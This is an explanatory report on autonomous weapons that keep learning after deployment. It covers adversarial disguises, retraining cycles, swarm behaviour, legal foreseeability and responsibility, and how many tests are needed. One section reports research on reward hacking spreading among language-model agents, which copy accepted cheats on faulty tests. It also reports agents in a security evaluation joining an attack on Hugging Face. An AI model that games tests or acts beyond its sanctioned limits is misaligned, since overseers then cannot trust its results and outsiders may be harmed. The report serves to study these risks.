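According to Kwik, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender can block an attack only by knowing of that particular weakness beforehand. Suppose a model has 50 exploitable weaknesses and testers have a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so even these very good testers will probably miss at least one. Kwik concludes that a military is not necessarily negligent if it doesn't know of such a weakness.

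The attacker still has to find the remaining weakness, usually without access to the model. But in a long war, an army can try one disguise after another on its vehicles and keep using the ones that help them survive.

Learning lets the defender respond after the first few failures. Kwik compares this to spam filters, which constantly adapt to new tricks.

### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a symposium on the law of future warfare discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that the other side's sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. The other side's weapons then need a software update. The Lieber Institute's account of the discussion, *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, says that armies facing such tricks should update their weapons quickly, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months". Each update may also need a new legal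 review.

In 2023 Russia laid car tyres across the wings of bombers at its Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as a classic way to confuse recognition software. That purpose is an American inference, and Moore's colleague Michael Foster called it "presumed" in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*.

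Moore's main concern was how quickly models could be retrained. If an army takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft despite the tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and make the model fail again. Central Command therefore sought tools that would let its own analysts build a new recognition model in seven days or less.

In 2026, Russian supply trucks appeared with black-and-white stripes and swirling patterns as Ukraine stepped up drone strikes on supply routes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Striped trucks look unlike the ones in the training images. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because the other side can retrain its model on thousands of images of striped vehicles (Radionavigation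 Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026)). Ukrainian officials say that their system also compares shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026)). These extra measurements should make deception harder, since paint doesn't hide the heat of an engine.

All these tricks are evasion, and at first they usually make a weapon miss a military target. Retraining the model to correct this can endanger civilians. Retraining on striped trucks is fairly safe, because few civilian trucks have such stripes. But if an army paints its trucks like delivery vans, a model that learns to recognise them may also give higher scores to real delivery vans, even if every label in the new data is correct.

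Testers could catch this, but the cycle leaves them little time. If the enemy changes its disguise every P days, the time left for testing is

t = P − (c + r + d) − u

Here c is the time needed to collect and label new images, r the time to retrain the model, d the time to install it, and u the number of days the update must stay useful to be worth sending. Suppose P is 14 days, c is 4, r is 2, d is 1 and u is 5. The time left for testing, t, is then 2 days. If the enemy starts changing its disguise every 10 days, t falls to −2, so the update would not be worth sending even without any tests. The army could accept a shorter useful life, collect fewer images or leave the model as it is. Faster retraining gives the testers more time only if commanders let them use the days it saves.

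Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the American agency that studies satellite imagery, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt, and that approval processes freeze models while conditions change. Pierson treats these approvals as an obstacle to rapid updates, but they can also stop a bad update, so an army that shortens them needs to keep the checks that would catch one.

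### Learning separately or together

Drones that learn on board come to behave differently from one another, so testers learn little about the others by testing one. If the drones share what they learn, one test can cover them all, but one mistake can also affect them all.

Suppose each of 100 drones learns separately and has an independent 2% chance of developing a serious fault. On average, 2 of the 100 will be faulty, and the chance of at least one faulty drone is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Now suppose all the drones share one model, which has a 2% chance of the same fault. The average is still 2, but there is a 98% chance that no drone is faulty and a 2% chance that all 100 are. An army should therefore expect scattered failures that are hard to trace if its drones learn separately, but long periods without trouble and, rarely, the same failure in every drone at once if they share a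 model.

In Kwik's hypothetical example, several platoons in the same region report similar deaths because their drones all mistake traditional clothing for a target. A shared flaw is quicker to fix, since engineers can correct the model once and send the correction to every platoon. But someone must first connect the reports, and each platoon may think its own case was a freak accident.

Weapons could also pool what they learn through federated learning. Each machine trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them into a shared model. NIST warns that a malicious participant can send false changes. The server then spreads the damage to machines that never saw corrupted data.

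### Unplanned behaviour in swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their actions. They rely largely on AI for communication, targeting and dividing up tasks, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Kwik warns that machines with simple instructions can behave unpredictably as a group, because each one responds to what the others do.

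In an invented example, each drone in a swarm attacks a vehicle if its score for "military" is at least 0.80. To use the group's knowledge, the designers lower this threshold by 0.05 for every other drone that has already reported the vehicle as a target. Five drones see the same bus and give it scores of 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.67 and 0.62. If they acted independently, only the first would attack. In the swarm, the first drone's report lowers the second's threshold to 0.75, so the second attacks too. The second drone's report lowers the third's threshold to 0.70, and so on until all five have attacked.

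Every drone followed a rule that looks reasonable, since agreement between independent observers is good evidence. But these drones were not independent, because four of them would have held back without the first one's report. Testing each drone by itself would not have revealed the problem. If the drones also learn from their attacks, each will save the bus as a confirmed target.

AI agents produced a similar effect in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity, and each tried to get its own jobs through by asking up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs, though no agent had set out to block it. Anthropic suggests that a common forum for agreeing on rules might prevent this, but jamming could cut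 a swarm off from such a forum.

Weapons on opposite sides can also affect one another. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compares the danger to "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before people can intervene. An army can test its own drones together but not against the enemy's current software, and if both sides' weapons keep learning, even a recording of their last encounter may be a poor guide to the next.

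### How bad behaviour spreads between AI agents

Recent experiments show that AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another. The agents were programs built on language models, not weapons, and most of them wrote code.

The largest study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed, and forbade them to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

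In Vaid's tests, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier work. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 20% of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been marked as accepted.

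Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents was 11% after one round and 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

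Vaid's agents changed their behaviour because of what they read in the record, while their parameters stayed fixed. A weapon with a frozen model could be open to the same influence if it planned with a language model and read other weapons' reports. A simple vehicle recogniser could not be, because it reads no reports. If engineers retrain the recogniser on a mistaken strike with the correct label, it should become less likely to repeat the mistake, whereas many of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even though it was labelled "rejected".

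In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models with a grading program that could be tricked, and the models learned to cheat. The researchers then showed the cheating code to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%, while GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1%. The researchers also passed work along chains of agents. On hard tasks, cheating sometimes persisted after the agent that introduced it had left the chain, and in one chain it increased as the code acquired more persuasive justifications. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally made cheating less common. Review by a separate agent reduced cheating, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

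Misconduct has also spread outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, traced how agents came across an unsanctioned message board and then joined the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore not have corrupted well-behaved agents, and how strongly the behaviour spread is still unclear.

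## When is a harmful change foreseeable?

An update can make a weapon forget a skill, repeat its own mistakes or learn from an enemy's false data. If the changed weapon then kills civilians, courts and armies will rarely blame people who could not have foreseen the harm. Discussions of learning weapons often confuse whether anyone could have predicted the exact attack with whether anyone could have predicted that the weapon might fail in that general way.

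In the earlier example, an update makes a drone better at recognising civilian objects overall but worse at recognising tractors. If the drone then kills a farmer, an engineer could have predicted that kind of harm because updates often involve such trade-offs, even though nobody could have predicted that exact act.

### How the harm is described, who is asked, and when

A failure can be very unlikely in its details and still be of a kind that people should expect. Suppose that a model could go wrong in 1,000 different ways during a year, each with an independent probability of 0.001. The chance of at least one failure is

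1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

After an accident, the developer could truthfully say that this particular failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, but should still have expected that some failure would probably happen that year.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) examines American negligence law, under which injured people can claim compensation from someone who failed to take reasonable care. Abungu expects injured people who sue to describe the risk in general terms, and developers to focus on a particular chain of events and call it too novel to foresee. For example, the farmer's family would say that the drone mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one, while the developer would say that footage from snowy roads had raised the score of red tractors seen from behind.

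A failure described in the broadest terms, as a weapon killing a civilian by mistake, is foreseeable for every weapon, so that description cannot be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A more useful description is specific enough to act on. For example, a tester who reads "an update may worsen the recognition of farm vehicles" knows which tests to repeat.

Whether a harmful change is foreseeable also depends on who is asked. A programmer may know that models forget without knowing where the drone will fly, and a commander may know that the fields are full of tractors at harvest time without knowing that the model changed last week. Neither knows enough to foresee the accident alone, so it matters who had a duty to inform whom. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) describes how a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion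 of Iraq. Investigators found that the designers had paid too little attention to discovering the system's weaknesses. As a result, the operators did not know about weaknesses they could have guarded against.

Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that humans cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that the people who could predict it with enough time and resources currently have the least incentive to try. If ignorance is a defence, a developer who looks for a fault and finds one loses that defence.

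Finally, what is foreseeable changes with time. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) cites work on catastrophic forgetting from 1999, so a developer today could hardly call such forgetting a surprise. Other faults are unknown when a weapon enters service but appear in several incident reports a month later.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known sceptical argument is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible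 if the candle explodes.

A manual cannot describe behaviour that a machine has not yet learned. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each crossing was, and uses this information to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be responsible for them. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the gap.

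Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, applies a similar argument to weapons. In American negligence law, an injured person must prove that the defendant's conduct was the "legal cause" of the injury, and courts came to hold that conduct is not the legal cause of a harm nobody could foresee. Scherer concludes that even the most careful designers cannot foresee how a learning machine will act, because they cannot control or predict what it will experience after it leaves them. What the machine learned after its sale would then be like an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the legal chain between someone's conduct and the harm. The argument is weaker in the many American states that, as Scherer notes, have dropped foreseeability from this test. Courts there ask whether the defendant created or increased the risk.

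To illustrate the problem, Scherer imagines a weapon that has fought in cities in the Caucasus. An American lieutenant in Sana'a, Yemen, orders it to attack any snipers' nests it detects. It fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house, killing ten civilians. It chose the house because snipers in the Caucasus had often hidden in houses with similar features. Soldiers who knew the area would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made this house a poor position for a sniper. The three officers who sent the weapon into action had all used the same type before without trouble.

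A soldier who has learned to use one howitzer can use any other of the same model. Scherer argues that with a learning weapon, an officer would need to know both how the model learns and what the particular unit has learned. What the unit has learned may be very hard to find out, because a weapon collects a huge amount of data in each battle and nobody can easily tell which parts will matter in the next one.

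If the three officers knew that the weapon had learned in the Caucasus, they could have foreseen the kind of harm it caused in Sana'a, though not the exact act. A model that has learned what snipers' houses look like in one country may well be wrong about them in another. An officer could have asked where the unit had served without inspecting its parameters.

### Choosing to field a weapon that changes

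A system that learns by trial and error must make errors, and Matthias describes these as an unavoidable feature of reinforcement learning rather than a product flaw. This partly answers the sceptical case, because a designer who knows that errors are unavoidable can foresee that some will occur and can ask what the worst of them might do. An error may make an executive miss a meeting if the system is a lift learning its building's traffic, but it may kill a family if the system is a weapon learning which vehicles to attack.

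In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning of its dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer alternative. Armies usually do have safer alternatives, such as fielding a model that no longer learns, testing each new version before release, or having a person confirm each target. These may work less well in battle, but because they exist, people can be held responsible for choosing to use a weapon that changes by itself.

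Abungu develops this reply for civilian AI agents. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can understand, which makes their systems opaque and unpredictable. Abungu considers it unfair to let them escape liability because of unpredictability they created, and argues that courts should therefore accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing something their developers did not intend). Abungu cites two legal scholars who reach similar conclusions. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch thinks negligence law needs only targeted refinements, because liability can still follow if the category of harm was foreseeable.

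Abungu would use the broad categories mainly to decide whether a developer owed the injured person a duty of care. Courts would still examine the details to decide whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness caused the injury. A developer who foresaw forgetting and repeated every sensible test might still miss a fault, but would not have been negligent, even though the harm was foreseeable.

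The argument that learning is an intervening cause also looks weaker when the harm is described by its kind. In Kwik and Van Engers's example, a gust of wind blows a missile away from a military radio station and into the apartment building next door. The person who launched the missile still caused the deaths if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. Learning is a weaker excuse than wind because the designers included it deliberately and expected it to change the weapon's behaviour.

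An enemy's deception is harder to classify. A soldier who disguises a truck to protect it may cause a drone to attack a civilian, which the soldier could not have foreseen either. Kwik and Van Engers suggest that if people can understand the model, it is easier to blame a user who knew, or should have known, that such a trick could cause a fatal error.

The responsibility gap is much narrower for fleet retraining than for on-board learning, because the manufacturer or the army regains control at every release. A weapon that learns on board may attack before anyone has examined what it learned. Even then, people decided to let it learn, and they could have limited what it was able to change.

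### Opaque models

A model is opaque if people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Kwik and Van Engers describe how opacity makes failures harder to foresee throughout a weapon's life. Testers can measure how often the model fails on their examples, but cannot list every situation in which it will fail elsewhere. A commander may understand a weapon's general purpose and still struggle to predict how it will react to a crowded market. After a failure, investigators may be unable to tell whether the operator's settings, the surroundings or the enemy caused it. Opacity can also shield both designers and users from blame, because people who don't understand the model can plausibly say they never expected the error.

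Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate international law. They also write that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave in an unforeseeable way. If this standard required a weapon's exact acts to be foreseeable, it would rule out nearly every weapon that relies on machine learning, including those with models that do not change after deployment. It makes more sense to require that the kinds of harm be foreseeable, especially since Kwik and Van Engers accept that the law does not require perfect accuracy.

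Even a model that has stopped learning is not fully predictable. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a barely visible change in the input can abruptly change the output if the model's training data have gaps or it fits its training examples too closely. For civilian products, they consider these weaknesses a more realistic concern than continued learning, because they expect safety rules to forbid learning that could make a certified product dangerous. That expectation is little reassurance about weapons, because they do not go through civilian product certification.

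Hua accepts that if a learning weapon normally obeys the law but malfunctions in a way nobody could foresee, perhaps no human is responsible for the resulting deaths. Hua therefore concentrates on prevention, and adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether the weapon's compliance with international humanitarian law is reasonably predictable. Only behaviour that affects compliance has to be predictable. A drone may take a route its operator didn't expect, for example, but it must be reasonably predictable that it won't attack an ambulance. Hua adds that designers should make compliance as predictable as feasible, rather than stopping at a reasonable level.

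Operators are another source of uncertainty. Hua points out that they may trust a sophisticated machine despite obvious signs of a malfunction, or override a sound decision because it looks strange. The weapon should therefore train with different operators in each battlefield scenario.

This test does not demand impossible predictions, but a weapon that passes it today may fail after its next update. Testers can repeat the test on each new version produced by fleet retraining, but with on-board learning, a commander would have to predict that versions that do not exist yet will also comply with the law.

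### The Drone case

Kwik calls a failure a "genuine accident" if it happens despite all feasible precautions, or if it was unforeseeable despite due diligence or extensive technical training. The main example is the hypothetical Drone case, in which a clothing pattern seen from one angle makes drones mistake civilians for targets. An army uses the drones in one region for a month, and several platoons report deaths there.

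Kwik treats the first deaths as accidents because the testers had done extensive work, the commanders had taken the precautions the law requires, and nothing in the available data pointed to the fault. Over the month, people learned more about the drones' model, though the model itself stayed the same. Kwik calls this change in knowledge an "epistemic transformation". Once the reports from several platoons are known, a repeat is foreseeable, and carrying on as before is unreasonable. This applies even to commanders whose own drones have never made the mistake, because all the drones run the same model.

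With some invented numbers, it is possible to estimate how much each report should change a commander's mind. Suppose that there is initially a 1% chance that the model has a systematic fault with local civilians. If it has, each platoon has a 30% chance of a mistaken killing in the first week. If it hasn't, the chance is 2%, from isolated malfunctions. A mistaken killing is then 15 times as likely if the fault exists, so each report multiplies the odds of a fault by 15:

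new odds = old odds × (0.30 / 0.02)

A commander who knows about only one killing should raise the estimated probability of the suspected fault from 1% to about 13%. A headquarters that receives a report of a killing from each of the three platoons in the region should raise it to about 97%. Even 13% justifies asking the neighbouring platoons about similar killings, since the suspected fault kills people.

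Commanders have to respond before they know the exact cause. Kwik considers several responses reasonable. A commander might stop using the drones, order extra reconnaissance and fly them only where there are no local civilians, or use them only for defence in such places. It would be unreasonable to keep using the drones after checking only that nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing. The reports show that the victims were local civilians, but not that their clothes caused the error. Until someone finds the cause, commanders should guard against the broadest plausible explanation.

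Kwik recognises that if nobody gathers reports, a reasonable commander cannot yet foresee the danger, so continuing to use the weapon is not unreasonable. An army could exploit this by choosing not to investigate deaths. Kwik assumes good faith and proposes continuous reporting and reassessment, but some armies will not act in good faith. In those cases, the people to question are the senior officers who decided against collecting reports, because they could foresee that unreported errors would happen again.

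On-board learning would make reports harder to use. If each drone had changed in its own way, a killing by one platoon's drone would be weaker evidence about the next platoon's drones. The fault might also disappear after an update, or a different pattern of clothing might begin to trigger it. But the reports would still show that drones of this type can come to mistake local civilians for targets, which is enough to make that kind of harm foreseeable.

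### Foresight in three areas of law

In negligence law, a court considers what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Foreseeing the general kind of harm can be enough, but it is uncertain how broadly that kind can be defined. Abungu cites work by Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who find it unclear how courts will decide this in AI cases. Different judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

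The targeting rules apply before the attack. The proportionality rule, for instance, depends on the civilian harm that "may be expected". Under the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried after the Second World War, commanders must be judged by the information reasonably available at the time. An honest and reasonable mistake is therefore not a violation. However, Kwik and Van Engers stress that commanders have to consider all relevant information, including the characteristics of their weapons. If a commander knows that a drone misidentifies 2% of civilian vehicles, the estimate of expected harm should include that figure, even though nobody can say which vehicles the drone will misidentify.

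Criminal law usually requires more than foreseeability. Hua writes that combatants are generally responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, but the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires the accused to have meant to cause a consequence or to have known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Commanders can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but Scherer says that this requires information that put the commander on notice of a violation, not just a foreseeable risk.

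The death of the farmer on the tractor could therefore be treated differently in each area of law. A warning that updates may worsen the recognition of farm vehicles could make the harm foreseeable in a negligence case, and a commander who received the warning would have to consider it before attacking near farms. The warning alone would not show that anyone knew the farmer would die.

The table applies these distinctions to four kinds of failure.

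| Failure | Who could have known? | What could they have known? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forgetting:** an update erases an old skill | Developers and those who approve updates | That updates can erase skills and, after repeating old tests, which skills this one erased | The general risk before fielding; the lost skill before release in fleet retraining, but possibly only after an accident in on-board learning |
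| **Unseen edge case:** a rare combination, such as a clothing pattern and a camera angle, triggers an error | Developers and testers | That some untested combinations would cause errors, but not which ones | The general risk before fielding; the particular danger usually after the first reports |
| **Corrupted data:** an enemy plants misleading examples | Developers and security staff; the enemy knows what it planted | That an enemy would try this and, if their checks worked, which examples were suspect | The general risk before fielding; the particular attack before retraining if checks caught it, otherwise often only after harm |
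| **Repeated error:** the weapon makes a mistake that people have already reported | Commanders, developers and anyone else who received the reports or should have | That the same kind of mistake was likely to happen again | As soon as the reports reached them, or should have |

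## How many scenarios would testing have to cover?

Testers can find a foreseeable fault before it kills anyone, but only if they try the situation that brings it out. A test scenario is one combination of the factors that might affect a weapon's behaviour. For the vehicle-recognising drone, these could be terrain, weather, time of day, distance, viewing angle, type of vehicle, camouflage, jamming, civilians nearby and enemy deception. If testers allow five values for each of these ten factors (for terrain, say, forest, farmland, desert, village and city), the number of scenarios is

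5^10 = 9,765,625

Trying each scenario once, at one test a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. An eleventh factor would raise that to about 93 years. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify an autonomous system. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, the legal scholar Milton Regan and the philosopher Jovana Davidovic call the range of scenarios for these weapons "immense, if not infinite". A list of factors also leaves out any that nobody thought of. In the Drone case, nobody had listed the one camera angle at which a clothing pattern looked like a target.

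### Covering arrays

In studies described in NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two conditions triggered most software failures. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a table of tests that includes every combination of values for each pair of factors. The table below is a covering array for four yes-or-no factors.

| Flight | Snow | Night | Civilians nearby | Netting on vehicle |
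|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Trying every combination would take 16 flights, and five is the smallest number that covers all the pairs. The reduction grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors with five values each have more than 95 trillion combinations, but *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) reports that as few as 45 tests cover every pair. Forty-five tests are more than enough to cover every pair for the drone's ten factors.

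None of the five flights includes the ordinary scene of civilians near an uncovered vehicle in daylight, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when those three conditions are combined. Bryce and colleagues collected data on how many factors it took to trigger known failures in five kinds of software. Tests of every pair of factors would have found 97% of the failures in medical devices, but only 70% in a server and 62% in network security software. Tests of every combination of six factors would have found all the known failures.

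Six-way testing costs much more. Any six of the drone's factors have 5^6 = 15,625 combinations of values, and each needs its own test, so the array must have at least that many rows. According to NIST, the size of an array grows roughly in proportion to

v^t × log n

where n is the number of factors, v the number of values for each, and t the number of factors that testers combine. Adding another factor is cheap, but dividing each factor more finely is expensive.

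These findings come from conventional software, and it's less clear that they hold for learned models. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies combined disturbances to image recognisers, notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. Testers must also reduce continuous factors to a few values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. Suppose they divide viewing angles from 0 to 90 degrees into five bands of 18 degrees, and a fault appears only in a 3-degree range within one band. A test at a random angle in that band has a one-in-six chance of finding the fault.

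Each test also needs a correct answer to compare with the weapon's decision. Computer scientists call the difficulty of determining that answer the oracle problem. On a test range, the testers know which vehicle is a tank because they placed it there. They cannot be as certain whether attacking it beside a clinic would be proportionate, so lawyers and commanders would have to decide in advance which answers are acceptable, possibly for thousands of scenarios.

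### From finding faults to estimating a rate

A commander weighing the expected harm to civilians needs to know how often the drone fails. A covering array cannot provide that rate, because it may give snow in the desert as much weight as a clear morning over farmland. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about a terrain warning system in an airliner. One failed test proves that the system can fail, but engineers need the failure rate to decide whether it is good enough.

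The measured rate depends on the mix of scenarios. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a model that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both have worked carefully, but with the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany the accuracy would be 90.7%. In general,

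overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each w is the share of one kind of scenario in actual use and each f is the failure rate in that kind. If an army moves its drones to another front, the shares change, and testers can recalculate the overall rate from their old results. If the drones learn, the failure rates themselves change, and only new tests can show by how much.

### The 3/n rule

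Suppose that a weapon fails in a proportion p of trials. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

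A 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. This is different from a 95% probability that the weapon is safe.

One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 630. Testers could accept the failure and continue to about 4,700 trials, which would bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000 if no more trials failed. If engineers correct the fault, they create a new version, and the count starts again.

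Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the weapon attacks. If autonomous drones attacked as often as Ukraine's drones hit targets in October 2026, and wrongly chose 1 target in 1,000, they would make about 257 wrongful attacks a month, compared with two or three at an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

A few dozen demonstration flights provide little evidence about rates this low. In *AeroEval* (2026), a test of drone missions programmed by AI, the improved system completed 44 of 50 runs, which gives a 95% range of 76% to 94% for its true success rate. Even 50 successes out of 50 would be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%.

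Some weapons may also react differently to the same scenario on different occasions. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that it was not clear that any proven methods existed for testing such systems. Testers can partly address the problem by repeating each scenario. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in aerospace engineering, calculates that 29 consecutive passes are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent succeeds at a task at least 90% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 99% takes 299 passes. Testing each of the 45 scenarios in the covering array would therefore take 1,305 runs at the lower standard and 13,455 at the higher one.

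### What the rule assumes

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent, the scenarios occur in testing as often as in use, and the system stays the same.

Trials are not independent if they share whatever might cause a failure. Suppose that testers use 3,000 images from 30 flights, and that the drone gets every image from a given flight right or every one wrong. This amounts to 30 independent trials, so the bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers statistical methods for trials that may be linked in this way. It also notes that testers can't expect driving software built on machine learning to be free of faults, so an assessment has to allow for some failures.

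In war, the enemy helps decide how often each scenario occurs. Suppose a drone fails half the time when it meets a certain decoy, and the decoy appears in 0.1% of test scenarios. The decoy then adds only 0.05 percentage points to the measured failure rate. If the enemy discovers the weakness and uses the decoy in 20% of engagements, it adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate in combat, even though the drone has not changed. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can make people overconfident for this kind of reason, especially in contested environments.

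Learning after deployment breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. A clean test record applies only to the version tested, because the next version may have lost a skill. If testers carry over no results from one version to the next, the number of clean trials required grows as follows.

| What the army fields | To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
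| One frozen model | 3,000 once | 300,000 once |
| One shared model, updated monthly | 36,000 a year | 3.6 million a year |
| 100 drones learning separately, each tested monthly | 3.6 million a year | 360 million a year |

The last row is optimistic, because drones that learn on board may change between one month's test and the next. Testers would have to switch learning off for the test, and the result would start to go out of date as soon as they switched it back on.

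Testers have little time even with a shared model. In the earlier example of an enemy that changes its disguise every 14 days, they had two days to test each update. At one trial a minute around the clock, they could run 2,880 trials, almost enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 208 days.

Better statistical methods can reduce the number of trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a sequential test, in which testers check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. This test cut the number of trials needed to compare two robot controllers by up to 32%. A 32% reduction here is far from certain, and it would still leave 204,000 of the 300,000 trials.

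Earlier evidence can reduce the count further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how engineers who already have strong grounds for confidence in a self-driving car could cut the remaining road tests to a feasible number. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing that initial confidence on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to have no safety faults.

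Suppose that engineers are 80% sure that a drone's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. For the other 20%, they cautiously assume a rate just above 1 in 1,000. About 1,700 clean trials would then make them 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This 95% is the probability that the claim is true, unlike the confidence level in the 3/n rule. If an update might have erased a skill and their initial confidence drops to 50%, they would need about 3,300 clean trials. The 3/n rule requires 3,000, so the previous version's good record would no longer reduce the number of trials below that.

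Engineers have to use judgement in deciding how much confidence to keep in a weapon after an update. If they retrained it on the whole archive and changed little else, they have a reason to keep most of their confidence. They have hardly any basis for estimating how much to keep when a drone has spent a month learning from its own unchecked guesses.

### Choosing which scenarios to run

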